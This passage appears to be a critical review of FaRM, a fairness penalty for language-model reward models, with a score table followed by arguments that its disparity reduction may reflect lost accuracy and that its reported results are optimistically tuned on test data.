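| Average disparity (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

FaRM reduced the average disparity by more than 40%, but every benchmark score fell by 3 to 11 points. For the Llama model, the loss looks more serious than the slight compromise Li and colleagues describe. Its shortfall from a perfect reasoning score rose from 5.5 to 13.9 points, so a language model trained with this reward model would receive considerably worse guidance.

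The gain in fairness may also be smaller than it appears. Suppose a reward model agrees with one group 66% of the time and another 60%. Replacing half of its choices with coin tosses would lower these rates to 58% and 55%, halving the disparity but leaving both groups worse off. FaRM's penalty pushes scores together, and the lower benchmark scores show that the reward models became less accurate, so some of the reduction in disparity could have happened this way.

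Li and colleagues say that agreement improved for groups the reward models had served badly and fell slightly for some they had served well. That would benefit the badly served groups, but the overall disparity cannot show by how much. They also tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the one that did best on the test data, which probably makes the results look better than they would on new questions.

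FaRM does not use any group's preferences. In the two-group example, it would give X and Y the same score regardless of what share of each group preferred either one. A language model trained on those scores would keep whatever preference between X and Y it started with. If one answer contained a factual error, the penalty would still push their scores together.
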